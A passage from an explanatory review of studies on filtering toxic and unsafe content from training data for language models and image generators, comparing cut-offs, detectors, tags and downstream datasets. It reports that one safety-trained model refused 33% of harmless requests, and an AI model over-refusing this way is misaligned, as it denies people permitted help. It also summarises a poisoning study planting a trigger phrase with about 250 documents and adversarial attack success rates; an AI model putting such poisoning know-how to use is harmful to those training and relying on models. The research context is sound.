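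The experiment varied the amount of 4chan text in the training data and never moved a toxicity cut-off, so it does not definitively answer whether developers should filter toxic text, although the team presents it as doing so. A 4chan thread is very different from a web page that scores 0.4, and the study does not show whether adding back such borderline pages would help. Perspective scored the output here too, although this time it had not been used to select the training data. In a test that did not depend on Perspective's ratings, the team attacked the strongly steered models with prompts optimised to produce harmful answers. The attacks succeeded 46% of the time against the clean model and 38.5% against the one trained with 4chan text, but with only 200 prompts the difference could be due to chance.

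### Training on scores instead of deleting text

A developer can also keep the toxic text and label it as toxic. Li and colleagues compared two earlier methods for doing this. MEDA writes the raw toxicity score into the training text, as in "toxicity: 0.1", while INST describes the post in words as toxic or non-toxic. To get harmless output, the developer starts the prompt with "toxicity: 0" or with INST's wording for a non-toxic post.

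The model trained with raw toxicity scores was slightly less toxic than the model trained with tags on one set of prompts (28.3 against 30.1) and slightly more toxic on another (22.0 against 19.0). For this use, raw scores seem to offer no clear advantage over tags.

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) rated web pages from 0 (safe) to 5, using the higher of two detectors' ratings. They kept the pages that scored 0 and had a language model rewrite those that scored 1 to 3 with explanations of the risks. They turned pages that scored 4 or 5 into conversations in which an assistant refuses a harmful request, and also turned these refusals into short moral lessons.

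The 1.7-billion-parameter models were given standard safety training, fine-tuned on school mathematics, and then tested with harmful requests. The fine-tuning step matters because even harmless fine-tuning can weaken what a model learned in safety training.

| Pretraining data | Harmful requests the model complied with |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 38.8% |
| Only text that scored 0 | 43.8% |
| The same, plus rewritten text | 33.6% |
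| The same, plus refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral lessons | 20.0% |

Keeping only the safest text made the model more likely to comply than no filtering did. Maini and colleagues think it was trained on too little unsafe material to learn how to respond to it. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by many of the same researchers using much of the same data, reports a similar result. Models trained only on safe text were the least safe straight after pretraining, when they generated text in the standard way. They also answered only 6% of trivia questions correctly, compared with 13% for models trained on the rewritten text and refusals from the start.

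These results don't necessarily contradict the earlier studies, in which stricter filters made models less toxic, because the tests measure different things. A polite guide to committing fraud is harmful but not toxic in Perspective's sense. A developer worried about abusive language and one worried about dangerous instructions could reasonably filter the same pages differently.

Maini and colleagues reduced the figure to about 8% by also inserting a special marker at random points in unsafe text. The model learns to predict the marker near unsafe material. During text generation, a search procedure drops the continuations most likely to lead to the marker.

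Some of that safety may come from refusing too much. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) found in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* that the published model refused 33% of harmless requests, about twice the rate of their own models. When they gave it their own post-training, it refused fewer harmless requests but complied with more harmful ones.

Their own method keeps harmful text and adds a comment to it. They scored 500 billion tokens (words or parts of words) with Maini and colleagues' detector and counted documents scoring 3 or higher as harmful. These made up 5.5% of the data. Another language model then inserted a short first-person reflection into each harmful document, judging its content by a written set of values. They also added reflections to an equal amount of harmless text, so that the model being trained would not link them only with harmful text.

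One comparison model learned nothing from the harmful documents, and another learned from them without reflections. The models trained with reflections resisted attempts to get around their safety training better than either. Because all of the models used the same cut-off, this is good evidence that how developers treat flagged text matters, as well as what they flag.

Minder and colleagues tried only one cut-off, between 2 and 3, so their experiment doesn't show where the cut-off should be. Maini and colleagues also fixed their bands in advance, but with boundaries between 0 and 1 and between 3 and 4. Neither study's tags would therefore be enough to reproduce the other study's experiment.

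Adding levels to a detector also doesn't guarantee a better measurement. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (2025) presents HarmFormer, a detector with three levels (safe, topical and toxic). The topical level could help developers who want to keep discussion of harmful subjects, but most of HarmFormer's false positives were pages that report on such subjects.

### Whether larger models would behave the same way

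None of the models in these experiments had more than 3 billion parameters. A study of other kinds of filter suggests that model size may affect whether filtering helps. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) trained models on random samples of Common Crawl, with and without filters that remove repetitive, non-English or low-quality pages. Most of the filters helped the smallest model. From 330 million parameters upwards, models trained on the unfiltered samples overtook those trained on the filtered versions, given enough training.

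For a full crawl of 240 trillion tokens, the team projects that a standard set of filters would stop helping once training used around 10<sup>30</sup> computing operations. That is about 2,000 times their estimate for the largest training runs so far. They cite a forecast that runs will reach a tenth of that level by 2030.

These were quality and language filters, not safety filters, and the main measure was how well the models predicted text. The study therefore can't show whether a large model trained on unfiltered pages would be safe. It does weaken one argument for strict safety filtering, that toxic pages are mostly junk and a model learns more without them. With enough computing power, even documents with their words randomly shuffled improved the models slightly. Mohri and colleagues also cite earlier work on image-text models that concluded looser cut-offs suit larger computing budgets.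 If the same holds for toxicity filters, two developers with identical views on safety could want different cut-offs because one can afford a much larger model.

Small experiments can also miss benefits. Minder and colleagues measured how often models at two scales chose the risky option in moral dilemmas. The model trained with reflections throughout chose it less often than the untreated model, by about 2 percentage points at 1.7 billion parameters and by 18 points at 3 billion parameters with five times as much data. Longpre and colleagues and Welbl and colleagues each report results for their toxicity filters at only one model size, so we can't tell whether the loss of toxicity recognition at a cut-off of 0.3 would shrink or grow in a model a hundred times larger.

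## Training experiments with images: how much the unsafe share matters

For image generators, the closest equivalent to these experiments is *No Safe Dose* (Friedrich, Helff and colleagues, 2026), which trained the same generator on several datasets that differed in size and in their share of unsafe images. Its definition of "unsafe" is broader than NSFW and covers nine categories, including nudity, violence, weapons, hate and self-harm.

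The team started with 7.94 million captioned images, all made by other image generators. LlavaGuard, a detector that several of the same researchers had built, flagged about 96,000 of these (1.2%) as unsafe. The team removed the flagged images to make a "0%" set and duplicated them to make sets that were 5% and 9.6% unsafe. It also made smaller sets of 1 million and 100,000 images.

Each generator had 1.2 billion parameters and trained for the same number of steps. It then made one image for each of 10,000 prompts, of which 9,000 were adversarial, meaning that they were chosen to provoke unsafe images. LlavaGuard judged the results:

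| Training images | Unsafe share | Unsafe images, counting copies | Unsafe outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.85 million | 0% | 0 | 16.6% |
| 7.94 million (the original set) | 1.2% | 96,000 | 20.6% |
| 8.24 million | 5% | 412,000 | 25.5% |
| 8.64 million | 9.6% | 829,000 | 26.4% |
| 1 million | 1.2% | 12,000 | 21.5% |
| 1 million | 9.6% | 96,000 | 26.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.2% | 1,200 | 23.5% |

Unsafe outputs rise with the unsafe share, but the rise soon flattens. Friedrich and colleagues summarise it with a curve, where $p$ is the unsafe share and $q$ the rate of unsafe outputs, both in per cent:

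$$q(p) = 16.6 + 10.6 \times \frac{p^{1.16}}{1.2^{1.16} + p^{1.16}}$$

On this curve, halving the unsafe share from 9.6% to 4.8% lowers unsafe outputs by only 0.9 points. Halving it from 1.2% to 0.6% lowers them by 2 points, and removing the last 0.6% lowers them by another 3.3. A loose filter on a badly contaminated dataset would therefore achieve little. The curve's exact shape is uncertain, though, because it has four adjustable numbers and the team tested only four shares.

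Each figure in the table comes from one training run. To measure the effect of chance, the team trained the 0% and 1.2% versions five times each and generated five batches of images from every model. Unsafe outputs averaged 17.7% for the 0% version and 21.8% for the 1.2% version, and the highest rate in the first group (20.1%) was below the lowest in the second (20.6%). The published grids of results probably contain a copying error, since in both, the first row and the first column hold the same five numbers in the same order. Leaving those out gives a similar difference, with averages of 17.9% and 21.7%.

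### Share and count

A dataset of $N$ images with an unsafe share $p$ has an unsafe count of $U = pN$. Larger web datasets usually contain more unsafe images even if the share stays the same, so it matters whether the share or the count affects the model.

Friedrich and colleagues used two comparisons to separate the effect of the number of unsafe images from the effect of their share. In the first, they mixed the same 96,000 unsafe images into training sets of different sizes. With about 8 million images, 20.6% of outputs were unsafe, and with 1 million, 26.2% were. In the second, they kept the share at 1.2% and cut the number of unsafe images from 96,000 to 12,000. The rate of unsafe outputs went from 20.6% to 21.5%, a difference that chance could explain. At the same share, but with only 1,200 unsafe images among 100,000, the rate was higher (23.5%), perhaps because the model had too little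 variety to learn from.

The first comparison cannot separate the effect of the unsafe share from the effect of the number of unsafe images used in training. Every model trained on 25.6 million images in total, counting repeats, so the number of unsafe images rose with the share, from about 310,000 at 1.2% to about 2.5 million at 9.6%.

The team addressed this in the revised version of the paper by training a model on a 0.6% unsafe set for twice as long. By the end, it had been trained on unsafe images as many times as the 1.2% model is in a normal run. On a subset of 4,000 prompts, its rate was 18.4% after the normal training time and 18.8% after double, compared with 20.0% for the 1.2% model. This suggests that the share of unsafe images matters more than the number of times a model is trained on them. However, this is only one run, and the 1.2-point difference between the two models is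 small for 4,000 prompts.

If the result holds, a filter that removes a given fraction of the unsafe images should work about equally well on 1 million images and on 8 million from the same source. A publisher could then test a cut-off on a modest sample of the dataset.

The result probably does not extend to narrow targets, where other studies have found that the number of examples matters. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) planted documents that taught language models to write gibberish after a trigger phrase. About 250 documents were enough for every model they tested, although the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. In *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?*, Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2024) estimated that Stable Diffusion needs 200 to 600 images of a person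 or art style to imitate them. They compared people and styles that appear with different frequency in LAION's data, and did not retrain any models.

These studies test whether a model can do one specific thing at all, while Friedrich and colleagues measured how often a model produces anything from nine broad categories. A developer worried about sexual images in general can look mainly at the share of unsafe images that a cut-off leaves in the dataset, but one worried about sexual images of a particular person also needs to know how many remain.

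### Ordinary prompts and adversarial ones

The unsafe share made a difference only when the prompt was adversarial:

| Unsafe share (sets of about 8 million) | Unsafe outputs, safe prompts | Unsafe outputs, adversarial prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.2% | 18.3% |
| 1.2% | 0.9% | 22.8% |
| 5% | 1.0% | 28.2% |
| 9.6% | 0.5% | 29.2% |

The headline rates are therefore so high because nine in ten prompts were adversarial. They do not describe what an ordinary user would see.

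Friedrich and colleagues attribute the 1% of images flagged as unsafe on safe prompts to detector errors. But each figure in that column is based on 5 to 12 flagged images out of 1,000, so the test could easily miss a difference of half a percentage point. For a service that makes a million images a day, that difference would be 5,000 images a day.

A user who keeps trying is also more likely to get an unsafe image than single attempts suggest. The team used the 0% model to generate 16 images for each of 256 prompts. About 16% of the images were unsafe, but 43% of the prompts produced at least one unsafe image.

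### What the quality scores miss

Filtering had no measurable effect on image quality. The main measure, FID, compares a set of generated images with a set of real ones, and lower scores are better. FID was 28.1 for the 0% model, 27.9 for the 1.2% model and 27.7 for the 9.6% model. Scores for how well images matched their prompts and how much people would probably like them also barely changed.

This result supports filtering, but it covers the loss of only 1.2% of the images, and overall scores can hide changes in what a model depicts. OpenAI reported such a change in its 2022 post *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations*. It had filtered its data for sexual and violent images at a strict cut-off, which removed about 5% of the dataset, most of it harmless. Filtering made the word "woman" 14% less frequent in captions and "man" 6% less frequent. For the prompt "a ceo", a model trained on the unfiltered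 data produced more images of men than of women, while an otherwise identical model trained on the filtered data produced images of almost only men.

OpenAI largely corrected the imbalance in the captions by giving some of the remaining images more weight in training. It trained a classifier to estimate whether an image came from the unfiltered or the filtered dataset. An image with an estimated 80% chance of coming from the unfiltered dataset resembled those the filter tended to remove, so it counted four times as much in training (0.8 divided by 0.2). The changes in how often "woman" and "man" appeared then shrank to about 1%. This method requires the removed images, so users of a dataset like DataComp, whose publisher deleted them, cannot apply it.

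Filters aimed at other content can have similar side effects. Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, tested a proposal to keep all images of children out of training data. The best detection method missed about 6% of these images, and filtering gave only limited protection against misuse. Filtering also made models draw older-looking women for the prompt "mother".

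### Nudity, weapons and hate

The unsafe share is a single figure covering categories that differ widely. The next table shows how much of the unsafe training data each category made up and how often the models produced images in that category.

| Category | Share of the 96,000 unsafe training images | Outputs, 0% set | Outputs, 1.2% set | Outputs, 9.6% set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 27.9% | 2.7% | 4.5% | 5.1% |
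| Sexual content | 13.7% | 2.4% | 3.2% | 3.9% |
| Violence | 14.3% | 5.0% | 5.5% | 7.1% |
| Weapons and drugs | 37.5% | 2.9% | 3.7% | 3.7% |
| Hate | 3.2% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 1.2% |
| Self-harm | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.6% |

Across the seven training sets, nudity and sexual content in the outputs tracked the unsafe share most closely. Removing the unsafe images, which made up 1.2% of the original data, cut nude outputs by 40%. Weapons and drugs made up the largest part of the unsafe data, but removing them had less effect. Hate and self-harm showed no reliable relationship with the unsafe share.

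Friedrich and colleagues suggest that a model has to see nudity to draw it well, whereas hate depends more on context, which the prompt can supply. That is plausible, but the evidence on self-harm is limited because the original set had only about 200 such images, so removing them could hardly have changed much. For the 5% and 9.6% sets, the team added equal numbers of copies to each category, which changed the mix of categories as well as the overall share of unsafe images.

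These differences are another reason to publish several kinds of score. With only an "unsafe" tag, a developer who wanted to prevent nude images would also have to drop the images of weapons, which were the larger group in this dataset.

### What "0% unsafe" means

The 0% set contained no images that LlavaGuard classified as unsafe, but the detector probably missed some. Helff, Friedrich and colleagues (2024) report in *LlavaGuard* that it caught 91% of unsafe images in their own test. Friedrich and colleagues also used only its default definition of "unsafe", although LlavaGuard can apply others.

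Friedrich and colleagues checked whether unsafe images that the first detector missed explained why 16.6% of outputs were unsafe. They ran three more detectors on the training data (Meta's LlamaGuard-3, Google's ShieldGemma and Stable Diffusion's safety checker) and kept an image only if all four classified it as safe. This removed another 14.7% of the 0% set, or 1.15 million images, and lowered the share of unsafe outputs to 13.6%.

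Even that modest gain is uncertain, because it comes from comparing single training runs, and the five runs on the 0% set had averages ranging from 14.5% to 19.3%. In a comparison of two sets of 769,000 images each, the stricter rule lowered the rate only from 15.3% to 13.8%.

Taken at face value, the figures show steeply diminishing returns. Deleting the first 96,000 images lowered the rate by 4 points, or one point per 24,000 images, while deleting the next 1.15 million lowered it by 3 points, or one point per 384,000. LlamaGuard-3 accounted for most of those extra deletions, and 93% of the deleted images had been flagged by only one detector.

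LlamaGuard-3 also shows how little a detector's strictness on one collection says about its strictness on another. It flagged 12.8% of the training images, ten times as many as LlavaGuard. On the generated images, it was among the loosest:

| Detector judging the outputs | 0% set | 1.2% set |
|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma | 19.3% | 22.9% |
| LlavaGuard | 16.6% | 20.6% |
| Stable Diffusion's safety checker | 9.2% | 12.0% |
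| LlamaGuard-3 | 9.2% | 11.0% |

The share of outputs flagged as unsafe varies about twofold depending on the detector, so no single rate means much on its own. With all four detectors, though, the rate was lowest for the 0% model, higher for the 1.2% model and highest for the 5% model. Three of the four were not used to make the 0% set, so the benefit of filtering is not just a result of using LlavaGuard both to filter the training data and to evaluate the outputs.

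Friedrich and colleagues argue that missed images cannot be the main reason unsafe outputs remain, since at least two of the other three detectors flagged only 1% of the 0% set. By their own results, 1% could account for a few percentage points, but not for 16. They first blamed the text encoder, the ready-made component that turns a prompt into numbers for the generator. Replacing it with SafeCLIP, an encoder that other researchers had retrained to suppress unsafe content, lowered the rate to 9.6%. In the revised paper, however, they removed the direction in the encoder's output that separates unsafe prompts from safe ones, and the rate did not fall. They now think the generator combines harmless things it has learned into unsafe pictures, which no cut-off on single images could prevent.

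The team also tried real photographs, since images made by commercial generators may contain less unsafe content than web images. They took 1.5 million from *MONET*, which its publisher had filtered with three NSFW detectors, and removed whatever LlavaGuard flagged. The resulting model produced unsafe images at a rate of 23.1%, higher than the model trained on synthetic data. None of these photographs had an NSFW score above 0.5 in the published data, yet at least one of the four detectors flagged 6.1% of them. Part of that gap comes from differing definitions of unsafe content, because an NSFW score does not cover weapons or violence.

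### Fine-tuning on safe images

Developers usually fine-tune a generator on a small set of attractive images before releasing it. Friedrich and colleagues did this with about 3,100 images that all four detectors had called safe. Every model became less safe:

| Unsafe share in pretraining | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16.6% | 25.3% |
| 1.2% | 20.6% | 26.6% |
| 5% | 25.5% | 29.9% |
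| 9.6% | 26.4% | 32.2% |

The paper stresses that the order of the models stayed the same. But the difference between the two sets that matter most in practice, the original and the one without its flagged images, shrank from 4 points to 1.3.

The 0% model's rate may have risen because fine-tuning made the images more realistic, so the detectors recognised more of what was in them. The training schedule was also extreme, repeating each image more than 1,600 times, but a run one twentieth as long raised the rate by the same 8.7 points.

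All these models belong to one family. A version three times as large gave nearly the same results (16.3% for the 0% set and 19.7% for the 1.2% set), but it is still small by current standards. Friedrich works at Black Forest Labs, which makes the FLUX generators and provided some of the computing power. The team has released its models, outputs and safety labels to other researchers, who can check the results.

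### Moving the cut-off itself

*No Safe Dose* varied the share of flagged images rather than a cut-off. For the 0.6% set, the team kept half of the flagged images regardless of how unsafe they were, so both mild and explicit ones remained. A cut-off removes the highest-scoring images first. It might also leave a dataset 0.6% unsafe, but the remaining unsafe images would be mostly mild ones, plus explicit ones that the detector had scored too low. The experiment doesn't show whether a model trained on that dataset would draw far fewer explicit pictures or would learn enough from the mild ones to draw almost as many.

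It also provides little evidence of how many harmless images a strict cut-off removes. The four-detector rule is the closest test, but it combines four definitions of "unsafe" instead of applying one more strictly. LlavaGuard labels images "safe" or "unsafe" without giving a score. Helff and colleagues write that the right threshold depends on the use and leave the question to future work.

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that trains image generators from scratch on the same data filtered at several cut-offs. Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1 used different cut-offs, but not as a controlled comparison. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) reports that, compared with an earlier model, the company loosened the cut-offs on its broad filters for sexual and violent images and added narrower filters for material such as graphic sexual content. OpenAI did this to gain training data and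 reduce the bias against images of women, but the card gives no figures for either effect.

Without such evidence, developers tend to choose a cut-off by how much data it leaves. *Haste Makes Waste?* (2026) trained a fast image generator on LAION-Pop, a subset of LAION-5B, using only images with an NSFW score below 0.2. The paper describes this cut-off as strict enough and notes that it kept over 90% of the images, but does not report trying another value.

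Random variation between runs is a bigger obstacle than computing time, at least for small models. The original runs in *No Safe Dose* took roughly 120 GPU-hours each, so training five models at each of six cut-offs would take about 3,700, not much more than the first round of experiments used in total. If the runs varied as much as those on the 0% set, five per cut-off would be enough to reliably detect a difference of three or four points in unsafe outputs, but not a one-point difference.

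## What downstream users did with published tags and cut-offs

In late 2022 Stability AI used the same detector to filter LAION-5B for two versions of Stable Diffusion. For version 2.0, released in November, it kept only images with a punsafe score below 0.1. For version 2.1, released a few weeks later, it raised the cut-off to 0.98, near the top of the scale.

Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) explains that the strict filter had sharply reduced the number of people in the training data, so users had to work harder to get good pictures of people, although architecture, wildlife and landscapes had improved. After hearing from users, the company loosened the filter to reduce false positives, and it reports better anatomy and hands in version 2.1. The document gives no figures for how many images either filter removed or how many of those showed people.

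The account is plausible because Leu and colleagues later found that this detector wrongly flags many photographs of women but almost no pictures without people. A strict cut-off would therefore remove many portraits but few landscapes.

### The reaction to version 2.0

The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests* reports that some users accused Stability AI of censorship. A community project called Unstable Diffusion planned to crowdfund unrestricted image models. Emad Mostaque, Stability AI's founder, replied that an openly released model could not include both children and NSFW content, so the company had to "get rid of the kids or get rid of the NSFW". He said users who wanted NSFW images could fine-tune the model themselves, because adding content to a trained model is much easier than removing it.

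Some complaints had nothing to do with the filter. Users found that adding "in the style of" the game artist Greg Rutkowski to a prompt no longer gave the expected result, and they suspected that the company had removed artists' work from the data. Mostaque said it had not. Version 2.0 had also replaced its text encoder, OpenAI's CLIP, with OpenCLIP, which was trained on LAION's data. By Mostaque's account, that data contained far fewer celebrities and artists than CLIP's. Differences between version 1 and version 2.0 therefore reflected at least two changes, the filter and the new text encoder.

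Mostaque's argument for filtering fits poorly with the company's next cut-off. By the ratios given earlier, a cut-off of 0.1 makes sense only if keeping an unsafe image is much worse than losing a harmless one, and 0.98 only if the reverse is true. LAION chose 0.45 in 2024 to remove most NSFW images from its own data, so a filter at 0.98 presumably let many such images back in. Stability AI says the looser filter still removed adult content, but the announcement includes no test of this and no mention of trying a value in between.

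### Why the two versions are not an experiment

Versions 2.0 and 2.1 share a text encoder, which makes them easier to compare with each other than with version 1. But Stability AI did not train 2.1 from scratch at the looser cut-off. It took the finished 2.0 models and trained them further. Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v2-1-base Model Card* lists the training steps, each of which updates the model on one batch of images. Added up, they come to:

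| Model | Steps at 0.1 | Steps at 0.98 | Share of steps at 0.98 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0, 512-pixel images | 1,400,000 | none | 0% |
| 2.1, 512-pixel images | 1,400,000 | 220,000 | 14% |
| 2.0, 768-pixel images | 1,690,000 | none | 0% |
| 2.1, 768-pixel images | 1,745,000 | 155,000 | 8% |

Both 2.1 models trained mostly on strictly filtered images, so a model trained at 0.98 throughout might differ from 2.0 much more than 2.1 does. But 2.1 might have improved even at the old cut-off, just from the extra steps. To test this, the company would have had to train a copy of 2.0 for the same number of extra steps at 0.1 and compare it with 2.1.

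Stability AI lists more data, more training and looser filtering as the differences between the versions. It also says that people had started getting much better pictures from 2.0 within days, as they learned new ways to write prompts, so some of the improvement users saw in December may have come from better prompts. The model card reports results for the models on 10,000 captions from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, but no separate results for people or nudity.

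The card also gives conflicting cut-offs for version 2.1. Its summary and list of training steps give 0.98, but its "Training Data" section gives 0.1. Microsoft's *stabilityai-stable-diffusion-2-1* catalogue page repeats both numbers. Most likely, somebody adapted the version 2.0 card and left the old paragraph in place. A developer of a children's product who read only the "Training Data" section would conclude that the model was not trained on any images scoring above 0.1.

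Because LAION-5B came with published scores, Stability AI could select the images again by changing one number once it had decided that its filter was too strict. If the dataset had included only a tag made at 0.5, using a cut-off of either 0.1 or 0.98 would have required running the detector again. A company that could afford to train Stable Diffusion could have afforded that too, but a smaller team might have settled for the tag.

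On Hugging Face, jrtayloriv, in *Can you release a list of all images that were filtered out*, asked for the ID of every image filtered out of the LAION data, to train custom models on those images. Anyone with LAION-5B's scores could have compiled such a list by selecting everything above the cut-off.

### Old tags in new datasets

LAION's word tags have stayed in circulation since 2021. TensorFlow loads LAION-400M's tag as a class label and adds a fourth value, "UNTAGGED", to replace missing or inconsistent tags. Untagged images remain if a user drops everything tagged "NSFW" but not if the user keeps only images tagged "UNLIKELY", and users might describe either result as "filtered with LAION's NSFW tag".

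The tags also remain in datasets that other people built from LAION's. One collection on Hugging Face began as a subset of about 60 million LAION pairs, which another user then filtered by image size, leaving 12 million pairs in the largest version. It still has an NSFW column with the old words. A few of the displayed pairs have a caption similarity below 0.3. LAION-400M excluded such pairs, so these must come from a later release. This supports the suspicion that LAION-5B's main files used the old style of tag.

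The page displays 100 rows, and going by their captions, nearly all are ordinary pictures of well-known men. Their tags are:

| Tag | Rows |
|---|---|
| NSFW | 27 |
| UNSURE | 30 |
| UNLIKELY | 43 |

The rows tagged "NSFW" include a technology executive's headshot, a television presenter in a dark suit and speckled tie, and an Irish health minister. Two pictures of an actor on a beach chair are tagged "UNLIKELY".

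These rows all belong to a single cluster of similar images, so they are not a random sample. Schuhmann and colleagues found that less than 1% of LAION-400M was tagged NSFW, but even when the overall rate is low, the tag can be nearly useless for some groups of images. A user who dropped both "NSFW" and "UNSURE" would lose 57 of these 100 pictures. LAION's rule of ranking category words may explain this. If no ordinary word on the list fits a plain portrait well, words like "sex" can reach the top two even with low similarities. The column doesn't include the similarities to those words, so users of the derived dataset cannot check this or correct it.

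It is hard to say how many models these mistakes have affected, because few accounts describe training on data filtered by the word tags. The clearest case is still the image generator LAIONIDE-v2. The maker of the size-filtered collection passed the tags on and kept pairs regardless of their tag.

### Borrowed cut-offs

A cut-off chosen for one dataset can be reused on another. In *SELECT*, Feuer, Xu and colleagues (2024) compared ways of building image collections for training classifiers, programs that name what a picture shows. They added five new collections to ImageNet, the standard one in the field, and checked their data for unsafe content with DataComp's recipe, including its cut-off of 0.1 for Detoxify's scores.

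Feuer and colleagues write that DataComp's 0.1 cut-off filters NSFW text effectively while minimising false positives. DataComp's evidence was weaker than this claim suggests, because Gadre and colleagues chose the cut-off after spot-checking unlabelled captions and never measured how many harmless captions it removed.

For images, Feuer and colleagues used a modified version of LAION's detector, without stating a cut-off. They report that they found no toxic images and conclude that the captions are safe, which doesn't follow from a check of the images. The zero is surprising, since DataComp's version of this detector flagged 14.4% of random web images at a cut-off of 0.1. Perhaps Feuer and colleagues used a much looser cut-off. They had also removed NSFW images earlier, when they collected pictures from LAION, but they report those losses together with duplicates and broken links, so readers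 can't tell how many images the safety filter removed.

Software can pass on a cut-off even less visibly, through a default setting. NVIDIA's *NSFW Filter* documentation describes part of a tool for preparing training data. The filter downloads LAION's detector on first use, scores the user's own images and, by default, removes those above 0.5. Users have all the raw scores and can set another value, but the example code also contains 0.5, so copying it has the same result. NVIDIA advises users to review a sample of scores and calibrate the cut-off for their purpose, though it is unclear whether many do.

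*MONET* was more careful and checked the cut-offs it borrowed against its own data. Its team tuned the cut-off for its own NSFW detector by hand, but for a public detector from the dating company Bumble it used the value that the developers recommend. It then looked at images just above that value and found mostly mildly unsafe or even safe ones, with the nudity often in sculptures and paintings. The team kept the cut-off anyway because it had decided to accept some false positives in return for fewer misses. For near-duplicate images, it adopted a recommended similarity cut-off of 0.75 and then inspected pairs of images in narrow bands on both sides of it.

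MONET also kept only those of LAION's English pairs that appear in the "safe" version of Re-LAION. This step removed 1.29 million images, more than the 1.19 million that MONET's three detectors removed afterwards. If this is the version LAION calls "research-safe", MONET's users cannot loosen LAION's cut-off of 0.45, because the images above it are not in the dataset.

A team that chooses its own value for one cut-off may still accept the default for another. *Haste Makes Waste?* set its own cut-off of 0.2 for LAION's published NSFW scores. To check whether the resulting generator drew nudity, it used NudeNet, which detects exposed body parts, at its default setting. That default is also 0.2, but the two numbers come from different detectors and are unrelated.

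### Chat logs with a "toxic" flag

Publishers of chatbot conversations have the same decision to make about text, and two of the largest collections went about it differently.

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) released *LMSYS-Chat-1M*, a dataset of a million conversations from websites where people try out and compare language models. They ran every message through OpenAI's moderation service, which scores text for categories such as sexual content, harassment and violence. It flagged at least one message in 54,427 conversations, or 5.4%. The team published the service's output and kept these conversations in the dataset so that researchers could study them.

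The team then fine-tuned a small language model to act as a moderator, using the top 1,000 flagged messages from each of five categories along with ordinary messages. Nobody could have done this if the release had left out flagged conversations. On a test built around toxic messages that an older version of OpenAI's service had missed, the model scored 0.65 on a measure that combines precision and recall, where 1 is perfect. The updated OpenAI service scored 0.36. Choosing messages the older version had missed was bound to make the test hard for OpenAI's service, but the test does show that the published flags miss a good deal of toxic content.

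*How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) relies on the same flags to analyse 777,453 of the English conversations, involving 25 chatbots. It argues that comparisons between chatbots are fair because the publishers applied one detector to all of them. This rules out bias from differences between detectors, but a single detector can still miss more in some conversations than in others. For example, if one chatbot's users rely more on innuendo, the detector could miss more of their conversations and make that chatbot look better than it is.

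For *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) collected about a million conversations by offering free access to ChatGPT to people who agreed to have their conversations published. They used two detectors: OpenAI's service, with its built-in flag, and Detoxify, with a cut-off of 0.1. They chose 0.1 "based on initial experiments", which they do not describe.

| Flagged as toxic by | Users' turns | Chatbot's turns |
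|---|---|---|
| Detoxify | 8.12% | 3.91% |
| OpenAI's service | 6.05% | 5.18% |
| At least one of them | 10.46% | 6.58% |
| Both | 3.73% | 2.50% |

Both detectors flagged only 36% of the user turns that at least one of them flagged. A dataset builder who requires two flags would therefore remove about a third as many turns as one who requires a single flag. Zhao and colleagues checked turns that only one detector had flagged and found that most were truly toxic. This supports counting a flag from either detector, although they do not report how many turns they checked.

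The word "toxic" is misleading here, because 88.5% of the toxic user turns were sexual by OpenAI's categories. Choosing a "non-toxic" version to avoid insults therefore mostly removes sexual content.

*ShareChat* (2025), which covers conversations from five chatbot platforms, uses a Detoxify cut-off of 0.1 because WildChat did. Using the same cut-off makes sense when the aim is to compare rates across datasets, but it doesn't show that 0.1 is right for either dataset.

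### A third of the conversations

A later and larger release, WildChat-4.8M, comes in two versions. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) reports that the publisher removed 1.54 million conversations flagged as toxic from the full version, leaving 3.20 million. This is a 32% reduction. The full version has "Full" added to its name, so anyone who downloads plain "WildChat-4.8M" gets the smaller one.

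A third is high given that the detectors flagged only about a tenth of user turns in the first release. The newer conversations may be more toxic. But if one flagged turn is enough to remove a whole conversation, as it was enough to mark one unsafe in LMSYS-Chat-1M, long conversations are more likely to be removed. If each turn independently had a 10% chance of being flagged, a five-turn conversation would have a 41% chance of removal, compared with 10% for a one-turn conversation. Real flags tend to cluster in the same conversations, which weakens the effect. C4's word list had a similar bias against long web pages.

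*Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (Gul, Laban and colleagues, 2026) trained UserLM-2.0, a model that plays the part of a human user so that developers can test chatbots over several turns. The paper started from the non-toxic version of the data and discarded every conversation with only one user turn, along with some others, which left 199,249 conversations. If the toxicity flag does remove long conversations more often, it disproportionately removed the ones most useful for training this model.

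The flag also affected what UserLM-2.0 learned to treat as human. Gul and colleagues trained a second model to tell real users' messages from simulated ones, and rewarded UserLM-2.0 when its messages passed as real. The real messages came from the non-toxic version, so the second model would have rated a simulated user who became abusive or asked for erotica as less likely to be real, although plenty of real users do these things. Two of the three detectors that measured the finished model's naturalness were trained on the same data, so they could not reveal the gap. This may not matter for testing whether a chatbot can complete a task, but a developer who wants to know how a chatbot copes with the public would need the version that includes toxic conversations.

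*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators* also trained its simulators on the non-toxic version of WildChat-4.8M. Other developers used the first release, and some of them probably kept the flagged conversations:

- **WildLlama.** Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned this chatbot on their own raw data and found it slightly better than two comparable open models on a test of helpfulness. The data ran only to July 2023. In April and May of that year, the detectors had flagged ChatGPT's replies even more often than the users' messages, so WildLlama probably learned from a fair number of toxic replies. The helpfulness test would not show this.
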